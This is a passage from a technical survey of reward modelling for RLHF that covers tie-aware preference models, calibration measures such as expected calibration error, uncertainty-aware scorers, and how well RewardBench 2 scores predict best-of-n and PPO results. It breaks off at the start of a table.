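Early tests of these tie models on language models used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The score $r$ equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt when the policy $\pi$ exactly solves the KL-penalised objective. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, so the policy's probabilities supply the scores. Replacing Bradley-Terry with a tie model gives a version of DPO that can train on ties.

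Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, first asked what happens when people follow the Rao-Kupper model but have to pick a winner, and so choose at random between responses they find equal. A Bradley-Terry scorer fitted to unlimited data of this kind learns, in place of the true gap $\Delta$, the gap

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-\Delta}}$$

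A true gap of 1.39 becomes a learned gap of 1.25 with $\nu = 2$ and 0.84 with $\nu = 5$. The shrinkage never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.22 for $\nu = 2$ and 0.96 for $\nu = 5$, so it matters most for small gaps. Larger true gaps still give larger learned gaps, so the order of the answers does not change.

They then tried to correct for the shrinkage on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons without ties. With a model of 160 million parameters, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 53.3% for ordinary DPO to 60.4% with $\nu = 5$. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the corrected version won 55.8% of decided comparisons judged by Llama3-70b and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen2-72b.

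These gains are hard to interpret, because the correction as described seems to work in the wrong direction. With $\nu = 2$, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to people's choices on a pair with a true gap of 1.39 would give a gap of 1.25. A correct method would therefore shrink the model's gap from 1.39 to 1.25 before computing the loss. The published procedure enlarges the model's gap instead, so training would settle at a gap of about 1.13. Held-out accuracy depends only on the order of the answers, so it can't show whether the gap sizes improved.

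Liu, Ge and Zhu needed tied labels for their main experiment. They lacked human-labelled ties, which they name as the main limitation of their work, so they used the two large language models as labellers. When asked whether the two responses in each pair were equally good, Llama marked 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5% of the data) and Qwen marked 3,553 (about 2%). Since so few ties would hardly affect training, they built smaller training sets with different shares of tied pairs. On each set, they trained one policy with ordinary DPO and another with the tie version, using one of the large models as the labeller and the other as the judge.

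The tie version's win rate rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when every pair was a tie. The all-ties result is weak evidence, though, because DPO normally starts with the policy equal to the reference policy. Every gap is then zero, which already minimises the tie loss, so the policy doesn't change. The result may show only that an untrained policy beats one trained on nearly arbitrary labels.

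Chen and colleagues built their ties from quality scores. A 7-billion-parameter model translated each source sentence 32 times, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored the results. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. For summaries of Reddit posts, the tied pair for each post was the one with the smallest gap under a policy already trained with DPO.

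Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response labelled as the winner, made the results worse. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions avoided this drop. Their best results were about as good as those of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, with a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy.

The score gaps on held-out Chinese translations show a larger effect. The table gives their means and standard deviations for $\beta = 0.1$.

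| Training | Gap on clear pairs | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

When reward models were trained on clear pairs alone, their score gaps varied as widely on tied pairs as on clear pairs, so a large gap was little evidence of a real difference. With the tie models, the average gap on clear pairs was more than twice the standard deviation of the gaps on tied pairs. However, the held-out ties were selected by the same rule as the training ties, and a person might not have called the answers equal.

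### Reward models trained on human ties

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have since collected human labels for video generation in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. Professional annotators compared pairs of videos made from the same prompt. For each of visual quality, motion and match to the prompt, they chose video A, video B or a tie. The dataset has 182,000 pairs made by 12 video generators. The researchers trained one reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and another with the Rao-Kupper loss under otherwise identical settings.

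On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry model gave many pairs that people had judged to be ties score gaps similar to those for clear preferences. The Rao-Kupper model put most ties near zero and kept large gaps for clear wins. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results and extends them to ties that people declared. The Rao-Kupper model should help methods that use the size of the gap, but a method that uses only ranks would still put one of two near-equal responses first.

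Liu, Liu and colleagues fixed $\nu$ at 5, which implies that equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, trains its reward model on human choices with the same kind of tie loss, also with a value of 5. A fixed value is convenient, but people may declare ties at different rates when judging visual quality and when judging match to the prompt.

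*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) instead derives tied labels from judgements of single videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail on a single criterion, such as whether the motion was physically plausible. In training, a pass beats a fail, and two passes count as a tie, with half a win for each. The paired videos can come from different prompts.

They include the ties to limit score differences among good videos. Pass-fail pairs only train a scorer to put good videos above bad ones, so it can give some acceptable videos very high scores because of an irrelevant feature. A policy trained on that scorer will then shift towards videos with the feature. Penalising score gaps between passing videos reduces these very high scores, but the scorer also gets no training signal for preferring an excellent video to an adequate one.

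Lian and colleagues don't treat two videos as tied just because both fail. Both can show a deformed person, with much worse deformity in one, and calling them equal would train the scorer to ignore a visible difference.

### Where ties come from

Two responses that both fail can still differ in quality, and so can responses that tie for other reasons. Some tied responses are equally good, like B and C. In other cases one response is better but the annotator can't tell, perhaps because both are long proofs and one has a subtle error. A tie can also appear only when developers combine the votes, because each annotator has a clear preference but the group splits evenly.

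A score gap of zero is correct for B and C but wrong for the proofs, because a "tie" from someone who can't find the error is no evidence that the proofs are equally good. For the divided group, a gap of zero predicts the vote but doesn't show that either response will disappoint half the people.

The Chatbot Arena votes give some evidence about the first case. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 user queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries as on the rest, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective queries as on the rest. This fits with the answers being equally good, since two competent chatbots will often both answer an easy factual question correctly.

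The difference between the two chatbots' overall ratings had little effect on how often votes were draws. Draws were slightly rarer only among the tenth of votes with the largest rating differences, with risk ratios of 0.89 to 0.96. Leaving draws out when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including draws, by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, while leaving out the same number of votes at random did not. A draw may therefore be poor evidence that two chatbots are equal, even if it is good evidence that their answers are.

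Disagreement is also common. Lian and colleagues had five annotators label the same videos both ways, and raw agreement was 77% for pass or fail but only 55% for pairwise comparisons. The raw figures exaggerate the difference, because the chance-corrected statistics imply that guessing would produce about 55% agreement on pass or fail and 30% on comparisons. Corrected for chance, agreement was still lower for comparisons (0.35) than for pass or fail (0.49), on a scale where 1 is perfect.

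### Whether one tie parameter is enough

Suppose 100 people judge each of two pairs of answers. For the egg answers B and C, 10 people prefer B, 10 prefer C and 80 declare a tie. For two answers to a divisive political question, 50 people prefer each, with no ties. Both pairs are evenly balanced, so either model gives both a gap of zero. Because each model has only one tie parameter, it must also predict the same tie rate for both pairs. The best compromise is 40% ($\nu = 7/3$ or $\delta = 4/3$), far from the actual rates of 80% and 0%.

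An unsuitable parameter also distorts the gaps in unbalanced pairs. If people split 80 to 20 and nobody declares a tie, Bradley-Terry gives a gap of 1.39, but Rao-Kupper with $\nu$ fixed at 5 gives 2.73. The gap is larger because, under Rao-Kupper, a decisive vote implies that the perceived difference exceeded a threshold, and $\nu = 5$ sets that threshold high. A scorer trained this way would exaggerate gaps on topics where people have firm opinions, and reinforcement learning would optimise more strongly on those topics.

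Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested the assumption on 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes about 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. With a single parameter, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models both had errors of more than 10% on ties. Rao-Kupper fitted slightly better, with an average loss per vote of 1.0095 against 1.0100 for Davidson.

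Giving each chatbot its own tie parameter lowered the Davidson loss to 1.0077. Over all the votes, this small drop amounts to a log-likelihood gain of about 3,200 for 128 extra parameters, which is strong evidence against using a single tie parameter for every chatbot. The same change slightly worsened the Rao-Kupper fit, which improved only with ten or more parameters per chatbot. The order of the strongest chatbots stayed stable across all these models, so better tie modelling mainly improved the predicted probabilities.

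The findings of Tang and colleagues suggest letting a reward model's tie parameter depend on the prompt. It could then be high for easy factual questions and low for divisive ones, which would handle the egg and politics pairs. But suppose 100 people compare the two proofs and split 10, 10 and 80. Their votes are identical to those on B and C, so even a separate parameter for every pair would give the flawed proof the same score as the sound one. Developers need other evidence, such as an expert's judgement or a check of the proofs, to tell the two cases apart.

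## Calibration tests: do score differences match human choices?

Calibration tests check whether the score gap between two responses to the same prompt predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. Researchers also call a reward model "calibrated" when its scores mean the same thing for every prompt, so that a score of 1.4 indicates the same quality for a recipe as for a proof. In what follows, "calibration" means the first property and "comparability" means the second.

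A scorer can be calibrated without its scores being comparable across prompts, and the reverse is also possible. Adding 5 to every score for the egg question doesn't change the gaps between answers, so calibration stays the same, but the scores are no longer comparable with those for other prompts. Dividing every score for every prompt by ten preserves comparability, but a gap of 2.0 becomes 0.2, which predicts a preference rate of 55% instead of 88%.

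### Expected calibration error

A single judgement of a pair can't confirm or refute a prediction of 75%. Testers therefore put pairs with similar predictions into groups, called bins, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of pairs in which people made the predicted choice. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed share in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\,\big|$$

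where $|B_m|$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. The table gives an invented example with 100 pairs.

| Predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response | Pairs | Pairs in which they did | Observed share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.00 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. The scorer is overconfident, because when the score gap is large, people agree with its ordering less often than it predicts. Its rank accuracy is 64%, since it put 64 of the 100 pairs in the right order.

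Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first, which can spoil the calculation, as Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) explain in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. Suppose a tester takes the probability given to the preferred response as the prediction, and counts it as correct if it exceeds 0.5. Accuracy is then, by definition, 100% for predictions above 0.5 and zero for those below. In the top row of the table, 22 pairs have a prediction of 0.55 and the other 18 have a prediction of 0.45, so prediction and accuracy differ by 0.45 for all 40. The difference is 0.25 for the pairs in the middle row and 0.05 for those in the bottom row, which gives an ECE of 0.29.

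This calculation depends only on the table's predictions, so the result would be 0.29 even if people's choices had matched those predictions exactly. Multiplying every score by 100 would bring the result close to zero, however often the scorer was wrong.

Shen and colleagues avoid the problem by entering each pair twice, once in each order. The outcome is 1 when the preferred response comes first and 0 when it comes second. In the example, this adds mirror-image bins at 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05, with observed shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The gaps between predicted and observed shares are the same as in the table, and the ECE is still 0.07.

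Even a correct ECE is little evidence of a scorer's quality by itself. A scorer that gives every response the same score predicts 0.5 for every pair. When each pair is counted in both orders, exactly half of the outcomes are 1, so the scorer's ECE is zero even though it can't rank anything. Averaging within a bin can also hide errors. If everyone prefers the higher-scoring response in half of a bin's pairs, and only 40% of people do in the other half, a prediction of 70% for every pair looks perfectly calibrated.

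Shen and colleagues also found that worse training labels can improve the ECE. They trained a scorer on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose preferences come from an AI judge, and tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark with one labelled winner per pair. The ECE was 0.183. When they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs, the ECE fell to 0.086.

Randomly swapping 30% of the labels pulls predictions towards 0.5. If people prefer a response with probability $P$, the chance that a corrupted label favours it is $0.7P + 0.3(1-P) = 0.3 + 0.4P$. A scorer that fits those labels exactly predicts 0.68 where it would otherwise predict 0.95. This happens to correct some overconfidence, and it preserves the order of responses because $0.3 + 0.4P$ rises with $P$. In the experiments, scorers built on the same 7-billion-parameter chat model kept 93.6% of their peak accuracy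 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs after the swap.

### Anthropic's 2022 measurement

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic reported an early calibration test on human choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for help and chose the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which became the rejected one in training.

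For the calibration test, the researchers held out 35% of the data, sorted the pairs by score difference, and compared the scorer's accuracy at each difference with the Bradley-Terry prediction. Scorers trained and tested only on the helpfulness data were very well calibrated. Those trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, meaning crowdworkers agreed with them a little more often than the score differences predicted.

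Bai and colleagues wanted to know whether higher scores in reinforcement learning would predict how often people preferred a response. With a calibrated scorer, a response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons. They limited this claim to responses like those in the training data, with scores in the range they had tested. In an experiment with two separately trained scorers, they also reported serious failures when reinforcement learning pushed scores much higher.

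The result is also limited because crowdworkers could mark how strong each preference was, and the dataset left out comparisons with the weakest preferences. Suppose a scorer predicts an 80% preference and people agree in 80% of the remaining pairs, but for every two such pairs, the dataset left out one near-tie that had the same prediction and would have split evenly. The true agreement rate across all the pairs would be 70%, so a scorer can look calibrated on the filtered data and still be overconfident on the responses a policy produces.

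The test also measures agreement with crowdworkers, who were a poor guide to accuracy. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A scorer that predicts their choices perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes.

On a separate test set, the scorers were confidently wrong on three pairs. In each pair, one response honestly admitted ignorance and the other was fluent but misleading. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The better response says it doesn't know. The worse one claims to have searched the web and gives a polished explanation, but it says there are 270 electors in total. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win. People wrote both responses, whereas the training data contained only model-written responses, so calibration had not been shown for pairs like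 this one.

Accuracy also fell when Bai and colleagues looked only at pairs in which both responses scored highly. They suggest that good responses are harder to tell apart, that the training data contain few of them, and that their scores are close together. The last explanation is compatible with perfect calibration, because a small gap should predict a nearly even split in human choices. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the gaps were the wrong size, but it does make the scorer less useful for ranking once most responses are good. To address this, they collected new comparisons and updated the scorers about once a week as the policies improved.

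### Scorers that estimate their own uncertainty

A score of 1.4 could come from a scorer that has seen thousands of similar responses or from one that has seen none. An uncertainty-aware reward model adds an estimate of how far the score might be off because of limited training data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four ways of producing this estimate:

- Twenty small networks each turn the same text representation into a score, and the spread of the scores is the uncertainty.
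- Eight versions of the language model, each with its own small set of trainable weights, supply the spread.
- A policy trained with DPO supplies the scores, and the spread comes from switching off random parts of its representation twenty times.
- A single linear layer supplies the score, and Bayesian statistics give the range of weights that would fit the data.

Suppose such a model gives egg answer B a score of 1.4 ± 0.3 and answer A a score of −0.6 ± 0.5. The smallest plausible gap is 1.2 and the largest is 2.8, so the chance that a person prefers B to A lies between 0.77 and 0.94. If C scores 1.3 ± 0.3, its range overlaps with B's, so the scores don't confidently rank either answer above the other.

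Because the scores have no fixed zero point, their standard deviation across an ensemble can overstate how much the networks differ in their preferences. If one network scores every response 100 higher than another does, the two rank every pair of responses the same way, yet the standard deviation of their scores for each response is about 71. The ETH researchers therefore train the ensembles with a penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centred near zero.

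The scorers started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions of the smaller models that other developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The three training datasets each contained roughly 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. All the tests used RewardBench, with each pair entered in both orders.

Most configurations had an expected calibration error below 0.10. When trained on UltraFeedback, the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models stayed below this level under all four methods. The smaller models' predictions clustered around 0.5, and their firm predictions tended to be slightly overconfident. No method was best in every setting. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that left the language model unchanged benefited most from starting with a trained reward model.

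These figures look better than the 0.183 that Shen and colleagues measured on the same benchmark after training on UltraFeedback, but the language models also differed. The ETH researchers chose their settings partly by calibration, limiting ECE to 0.05 on about 1,000 UltraFeedback validation pairs. All four methods estimate uncertainty, so the comparison can't show that estimating it improves calibration.

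*RewardUQ* also measures the calibration of the upper and lower bounds. Its bound error counts only cases where the observed preference rate falls outside the predicted range, and was typically below 0.04. A model could get a bound error of zero by always predicting a range from 0 to 1, so the researchers also used a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors. They tested the scorers only on fixed pairs, so the results don't show whether the uncertainty estimates remain useful when reinforcement learning is used to optimise for high scores.

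### Scores with a fixed meaning

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural threshold for a good response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a scorer that rates each response from 1 to 9 and gives a probability for every rating. It asks a language model for a score and reads off the probabilities that the next token is each of the nine digits. The chance that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ is the chance that its rating is higher:

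$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p(i \mid x, y_c) \sum_{j<i} p(j \mid x, y_r)$$

Suppose the chosen response has a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6, and the rejected response is equally likely to get a 7 or a 5. An 8 always wins and a 6 wins half the time, so the chosen response gets the higher rating with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Training raises this probability. For ranking, each response's score is its average rating, here 7.2 and 6.0.

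Comparisons alone still don't determine what a rating of 7 means. The developers therefore trained another version with quality labels. It should rate bad responses 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6, and good ones 7 to 9. GPT-4o supplied the labels for general data, and the developers corrected them by hand where a task had a checkable answer.

They measured expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench by adding up the probabilities within each of the three quality tiers. If a calibrated model gives each of a set of responses an 80% chance of being good, about 80% of them should be good. The table shows the results, in per cent, for models with 32 billion parameters. Tier accuracy appears to be the share of responses placed in the correct tier.

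| Model | Tier accuracy | ECE on tiers | Accuracy on RewardBench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.56 | 26.72 | not given |
| Ordinal model, comparisons only | 81.04 | 10.62 | 91.3 |
| Ordinal model with quality labels | 90.90 | 5.18 | 88.9 |

The large fall from 26.72% to 5.18% seems to be measured against the language model before any reward training, not against a Bradley-Terry scorer. GPT-4o also helped to verify the test labels, so the model with quality labels may have learned some of GPT-4o's labelling patterns. The figures measure agreement with tier labels, not with the rate at which people prefer one response to another, so they aren't comparable with the ECEs in *RewardUQ*.

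The two ordinal models show that calibration can improve without ranking improving. Adding quality labels halved the ECE on tiers but lowered the accuracy on pairs by 2.4 percentage points. The average accuracy over four benchmarks hardly changed, from 74.2% to 73.9%. A developer would probably choose the version with quality labels to reject all responses below a certain quality, but would have little reason to choose it just to find the better response in each pair.

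### Comparing scores across prompts

*InfAlign* (2024), a paper on training policies for the selection method that will be used after training, directly tests whether scores are comparable across prompts. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and compared each response's score with its rank among the responses to the same prompt. The relation differed by prompt, so a score near the top for one prompt could be ordinary for another.

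Their correction replaces the score with the response's rank among responses from the reference policy:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

A response that outscores 93 of 100 samples, with no ties, gets 0.93. If the four egg answers were the only samples, a new answer scoring 1.35 would beat A and C and get 0.5. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, or stretching them, leaves these values unchanged. The corrected scores have the same spread from 0 to 1 for every prompt.

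The correction also removes some real differences. If the reference policy answers cooking questions well but writes poor proofs, the best of 100 bad proofs still gets a corrected score close to 1, the same as the best of 100 good recipes. Rank data can't show whether a prompt has an arbitrarily low zero point or the policy does badly on it, because scores are low throughout in both cases. The ordinal model with quality labels could in principle separate the two cases, since its training data include judgements of single responses.

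Ranks are also coarse at the top. With 100 samples, every response that outscores all of them gets the same value of 1, whether it is slightly or much better. A policy that improves far beyond the reference policy would get no further signal from such an estimate.

Corrected scores are not calibrated preference probabilities either. Two of them can differ by at most 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula cannot predict a preference rate above 73%, even between an excellent response and a useless one. *InfAlign* instead transforms the ranks to suit the selection method, such as best-of-n, and uses the result as the reward in training.

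### Favouring one model's answers

Scores can also be biased by which model wrote the response. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models systematically give some language models' outputs higher scores than those models' standing among human voters would justify. It corrects for this using ratings from Chatbot Arena.

These ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a difference of about 174 points corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 1. If model N is rated 100 points above model M, voters should prefer N's answer about 64% of the time. Suppose the predicted rate from a reward model's scores is only 40%. If the score gap between N and M is the same for every prompt, lowering all of M's scores by 0.98 raises the predicted rate to 64%. *CHARM* finds an offset of this kind, uses the adjusted scores to relabel pairs of responses from the two models, and trains the reward model further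 on the new labels.

An offset for each model affects comparisons between models and the labels a scorer gives to training pairs with answers from different models. It can't affect best-of-n selection when all the candidates come from one policy, because it moves all their scores equally. Retraining the scorer could also help in reinforcement learning. If a scorer overvalues model M because of M's style, a policy trained on its scores may copy that style, and a retrained scorer might reward the style less.

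Matching a single win rate is a weak test of calibration, though. The scorer could overvalue M on coding, undervalue it on history, and still average exactly 64%. Voters may also like M's style more or less than they should, and the correction would add that bias to the scores.

### What rescaling can repair

The scorer in the first table was overconfident, and halving all its scores mostly fixes this. The predictions of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 become 0.525, 0.634 and 0.813, while the observed shares are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.80. The ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.02. Halving is strictly increasing, meaning the higher of two scores stays higher, so the scorer still orders 64 of the 100 pairs correctly.

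Whether this matters depends on how developers use the scores. The table compares halving with the rank correction from *InfAlign*, assuming exact ranks.

| Use | Halving every score | Replacing scores with ranks for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Same response | Same response |
| Keeping the highest-scoring responses over many prompts | Same responses | Can select different responses |
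| Predicting how often people prefer a response | Better predictions in this example | Bradley-Terry predictions no longer valid |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Same effect as doubling $\beta$ | Changes the size of gaps within and between prompts |

Better calibration most directly improves forecasts of human preference and decisions that depend on them, such as which pairs to send to human labellers. In reinforcement learning, the optimal policy depends on $r/\beta$, so halving the scores does not help a developer who already tunes $\beta$ by experiment. But shrinking large score gaps more than small ones would change the policy in a way that no choice of $\beta$ could reproduce.

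A strictly increasing change to the scores cannot correct a wrong order, so best-of-4 would still return the wrong answer to the egg question. ECE is also insensitive to such errors. Moving the worst of a thousand responses to first place affects only 0.2% of the pairs, so it can change the ECE by at most 0.002. Detecting this error requires a test of tail calibration, which uses only the highest-scoring responses.

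## Benchmark studies: ranking accuracy and what it predicts

Developers usually compare reward models by how accurately the models rank responses whose correct order is known. This takes far less compute than training and testing a policy with every candidate reward model. But as *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out, it was an open question whether accuracy on a fixed dataset predicts how the trained policy will perform. Two research groups have tested this by building benchmarks and comparing reward models' scores with their results in use.

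### From an ordering to a number

The simplest benchmarks pair one preferred response with one rejected response, so a scorer that guesses gets 50%. Newer ones often set one correct response against several incorrect ones. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines rank accuracy for this general case, with $K$ incorrect responses to each prompt. In symbols, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\,r(x,y^+) > \max_{k \le K} r(x,y_k^-)\Big]$$

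where $S$ is the set of test examples, $y^+$ is the correct response, $y_k^-$ are the incorrect ones, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The correct response has to outscore the highest-scoring incorrect one. In the egg example, B scores 1.4, so it beats A (−0.6) and loses to D (1.9). A benchmark that paired B with A would give the scorer full marks. One that set B against A, D and another wrong answer would give it zero.

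Random guessing picks the correct response out of four 25% of the time. For a good scorer, how much harder the four-way test is than comparing pairs depends on how its errors are spread across prompts. Suppose a scorer orders 90% of the correct-incorrect pairs correctly on 100 prompts with three incorrect responses each. It gets 30 of the 300 pairs wrong. Its four-way accuracy is 70% if those errors fall on 30 different prompts, but 90% if they fall on only ten.

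If the scorer's errors follow the Plackett-Luce model and the correct response leads each incorrect one by $d$, it beats a single incorrect response with probability $e^d/(e^d+1)$ and ranks first against three with probability $e^d/(e^d+3)$. A pairwise accuracy of 90% means $e^d = 9$, so the four-way accuracy is 9/12, or 75%. A pairwise accuracy of 80% gives a four-way accuracy of 57%.

### RewardBench 2

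*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduced a benchmark of this four-way kind with 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots. Most earlier benchmarks reused prompts from the tests that developers also run on finished policies, so a correlation between benchmark and test scores could partly reflect the shared prompts. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against twenty such tests and found none in common.

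The last column of the table gives the highest score that any listed model reached in each domain.

| Domain | Prompts | What the scorer has to tell apart | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An accurate answer from three with factual errors | 87.2 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | An answer that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u, from three that break it | 66.3 |
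| Math | 183 | A correct solution from three incorrect ones | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | An appropriate refusal from three responses that comply | 96.9 |
| Focus | 495 | An answer to the question from three that answer a slightly different one | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | All the correct answers from all the incorrect ones | 90.6 |

The researchers obtained the correct and incorrect responses differently in each domain. For precise instructions, programs checked whether each response followed the instruction. All four responses to a prompt came from the same language model, so that the one following the instruction wouldn't also be the better written one. For Factuality, some responses contained natural errors, and others came from models told to include subtle mistakes. GPT-4o sorted the responses into correct and incorrect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the result, and the researchers dropped the roughly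 30% of examples on which the two models disagreed.

Reward models detected the natural factual errors less reliably than the planted ones. For Focus, the incorrect responses were answers to prompts that a language model had slightly rewritten, which may help explain why scores there are close to 100%. A policy in training makes natural errors, so high accuracy on constructed errors is weaker evidence of how well a reward model will judge that policy's answers.

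The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The highest in the published results is 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. General-purpose language models used as judges scored lower overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5, although it had the highest score in Math. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *RewardBench 2* covers 188 evaluated systems and classes the benchmark as not saturated, meaning that scores can still rise. The lab's *RewardBench* entry classes the first version as saturated. The benchmark's maintainers have frozen the first version's leaderboard, and they warn on Hugging Face that many of its top models were trained on contaminated data.

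Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. Malik and colleagues attribute this to harder data, but the change from two responses to four could account for much of it. One of their reward models got 88.9% on the first version. The Plackett-Luce conversion predicts 73% for a four-way test of equal difficulty, and the model got 72.6% on RewardBench 2. Another fell from 85.9% to 68.0%, where the conversion predicts 67%. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks weight their parts differently and the Ties section of RewardBench 2 has its own scoring rule.

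### Scoring several correct answers

The Ties domain covers prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones. A scorer has to pass two tests on each prompt:

- Every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect answer.
- The gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

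The domain score is a weighted combination of the two results. The table shows three invented scorers, P, Q and R. Each ranks blue highest and indigo lowest among the seven colours, and pink highest among the wrong answers.

| Scorer | Blue | Indigo | Pink | Indigo minus pink | Blue minus indigo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Passes both tests |
| Q | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Passes only the first |
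| R | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.4 | Fails both |

No scorer can pass the second test and fail the first, because the gap among the correct answers is never negative.

Q always puts a correct answer first, so it would do no harm in best-of-n. But in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy raises the odds of "blue" against "indigo" by a factor of $e^{2.8} \approx 16$, and the odds of "indigo" against "pink" by only $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$. Training would favour "blue" over "indigo", though both are correct, more strongly than it would favour "indigo" over "pink", which is wrong. Malik and colleagues designed the second test to detect this.

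The other five domains depend only on the order of the scores, but the second Ties test also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Adding a constant to all the scores or doubling them doesn't change the result. Compressing only the high scores would keep the order the same, but could bring the scores for blue and indigo close enough for Q to pass.

### Benchmark scores and best-of-16 results

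Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models select answers. They used seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and general chat. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each question. Each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest, and the researchers graded that answer as if it were the only one the language model had written.

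The average grade had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score. Pearson correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Among the six domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with the average grade. Math scores predicted results on mathematics and coding tests especially well. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven tests requires the skills they measure.

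The figure of 0.87 depends on which language model wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger models, but more of these models' 16 answers were correct, which left the reward models with less to distinguish. Scores on the seven tests then no longer correlated even with one another, so the researchers kept the weaker model. Their result is good evidence that the benchmark identifies reward models that can avoid wrong answers in a mixed set. It is much weaker evidence that the benchmark identifies those that can choose among good answers, which Bai and colleagues had already found harder for their reward models.

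### Benchmark scores and reinforcement learning

In a second study, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. A version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3.

The researchers deliberately trained three of the 17 reward models on flipped preferences. Three others started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rather than a Tulu model. The table gives the range of results in each group.

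| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
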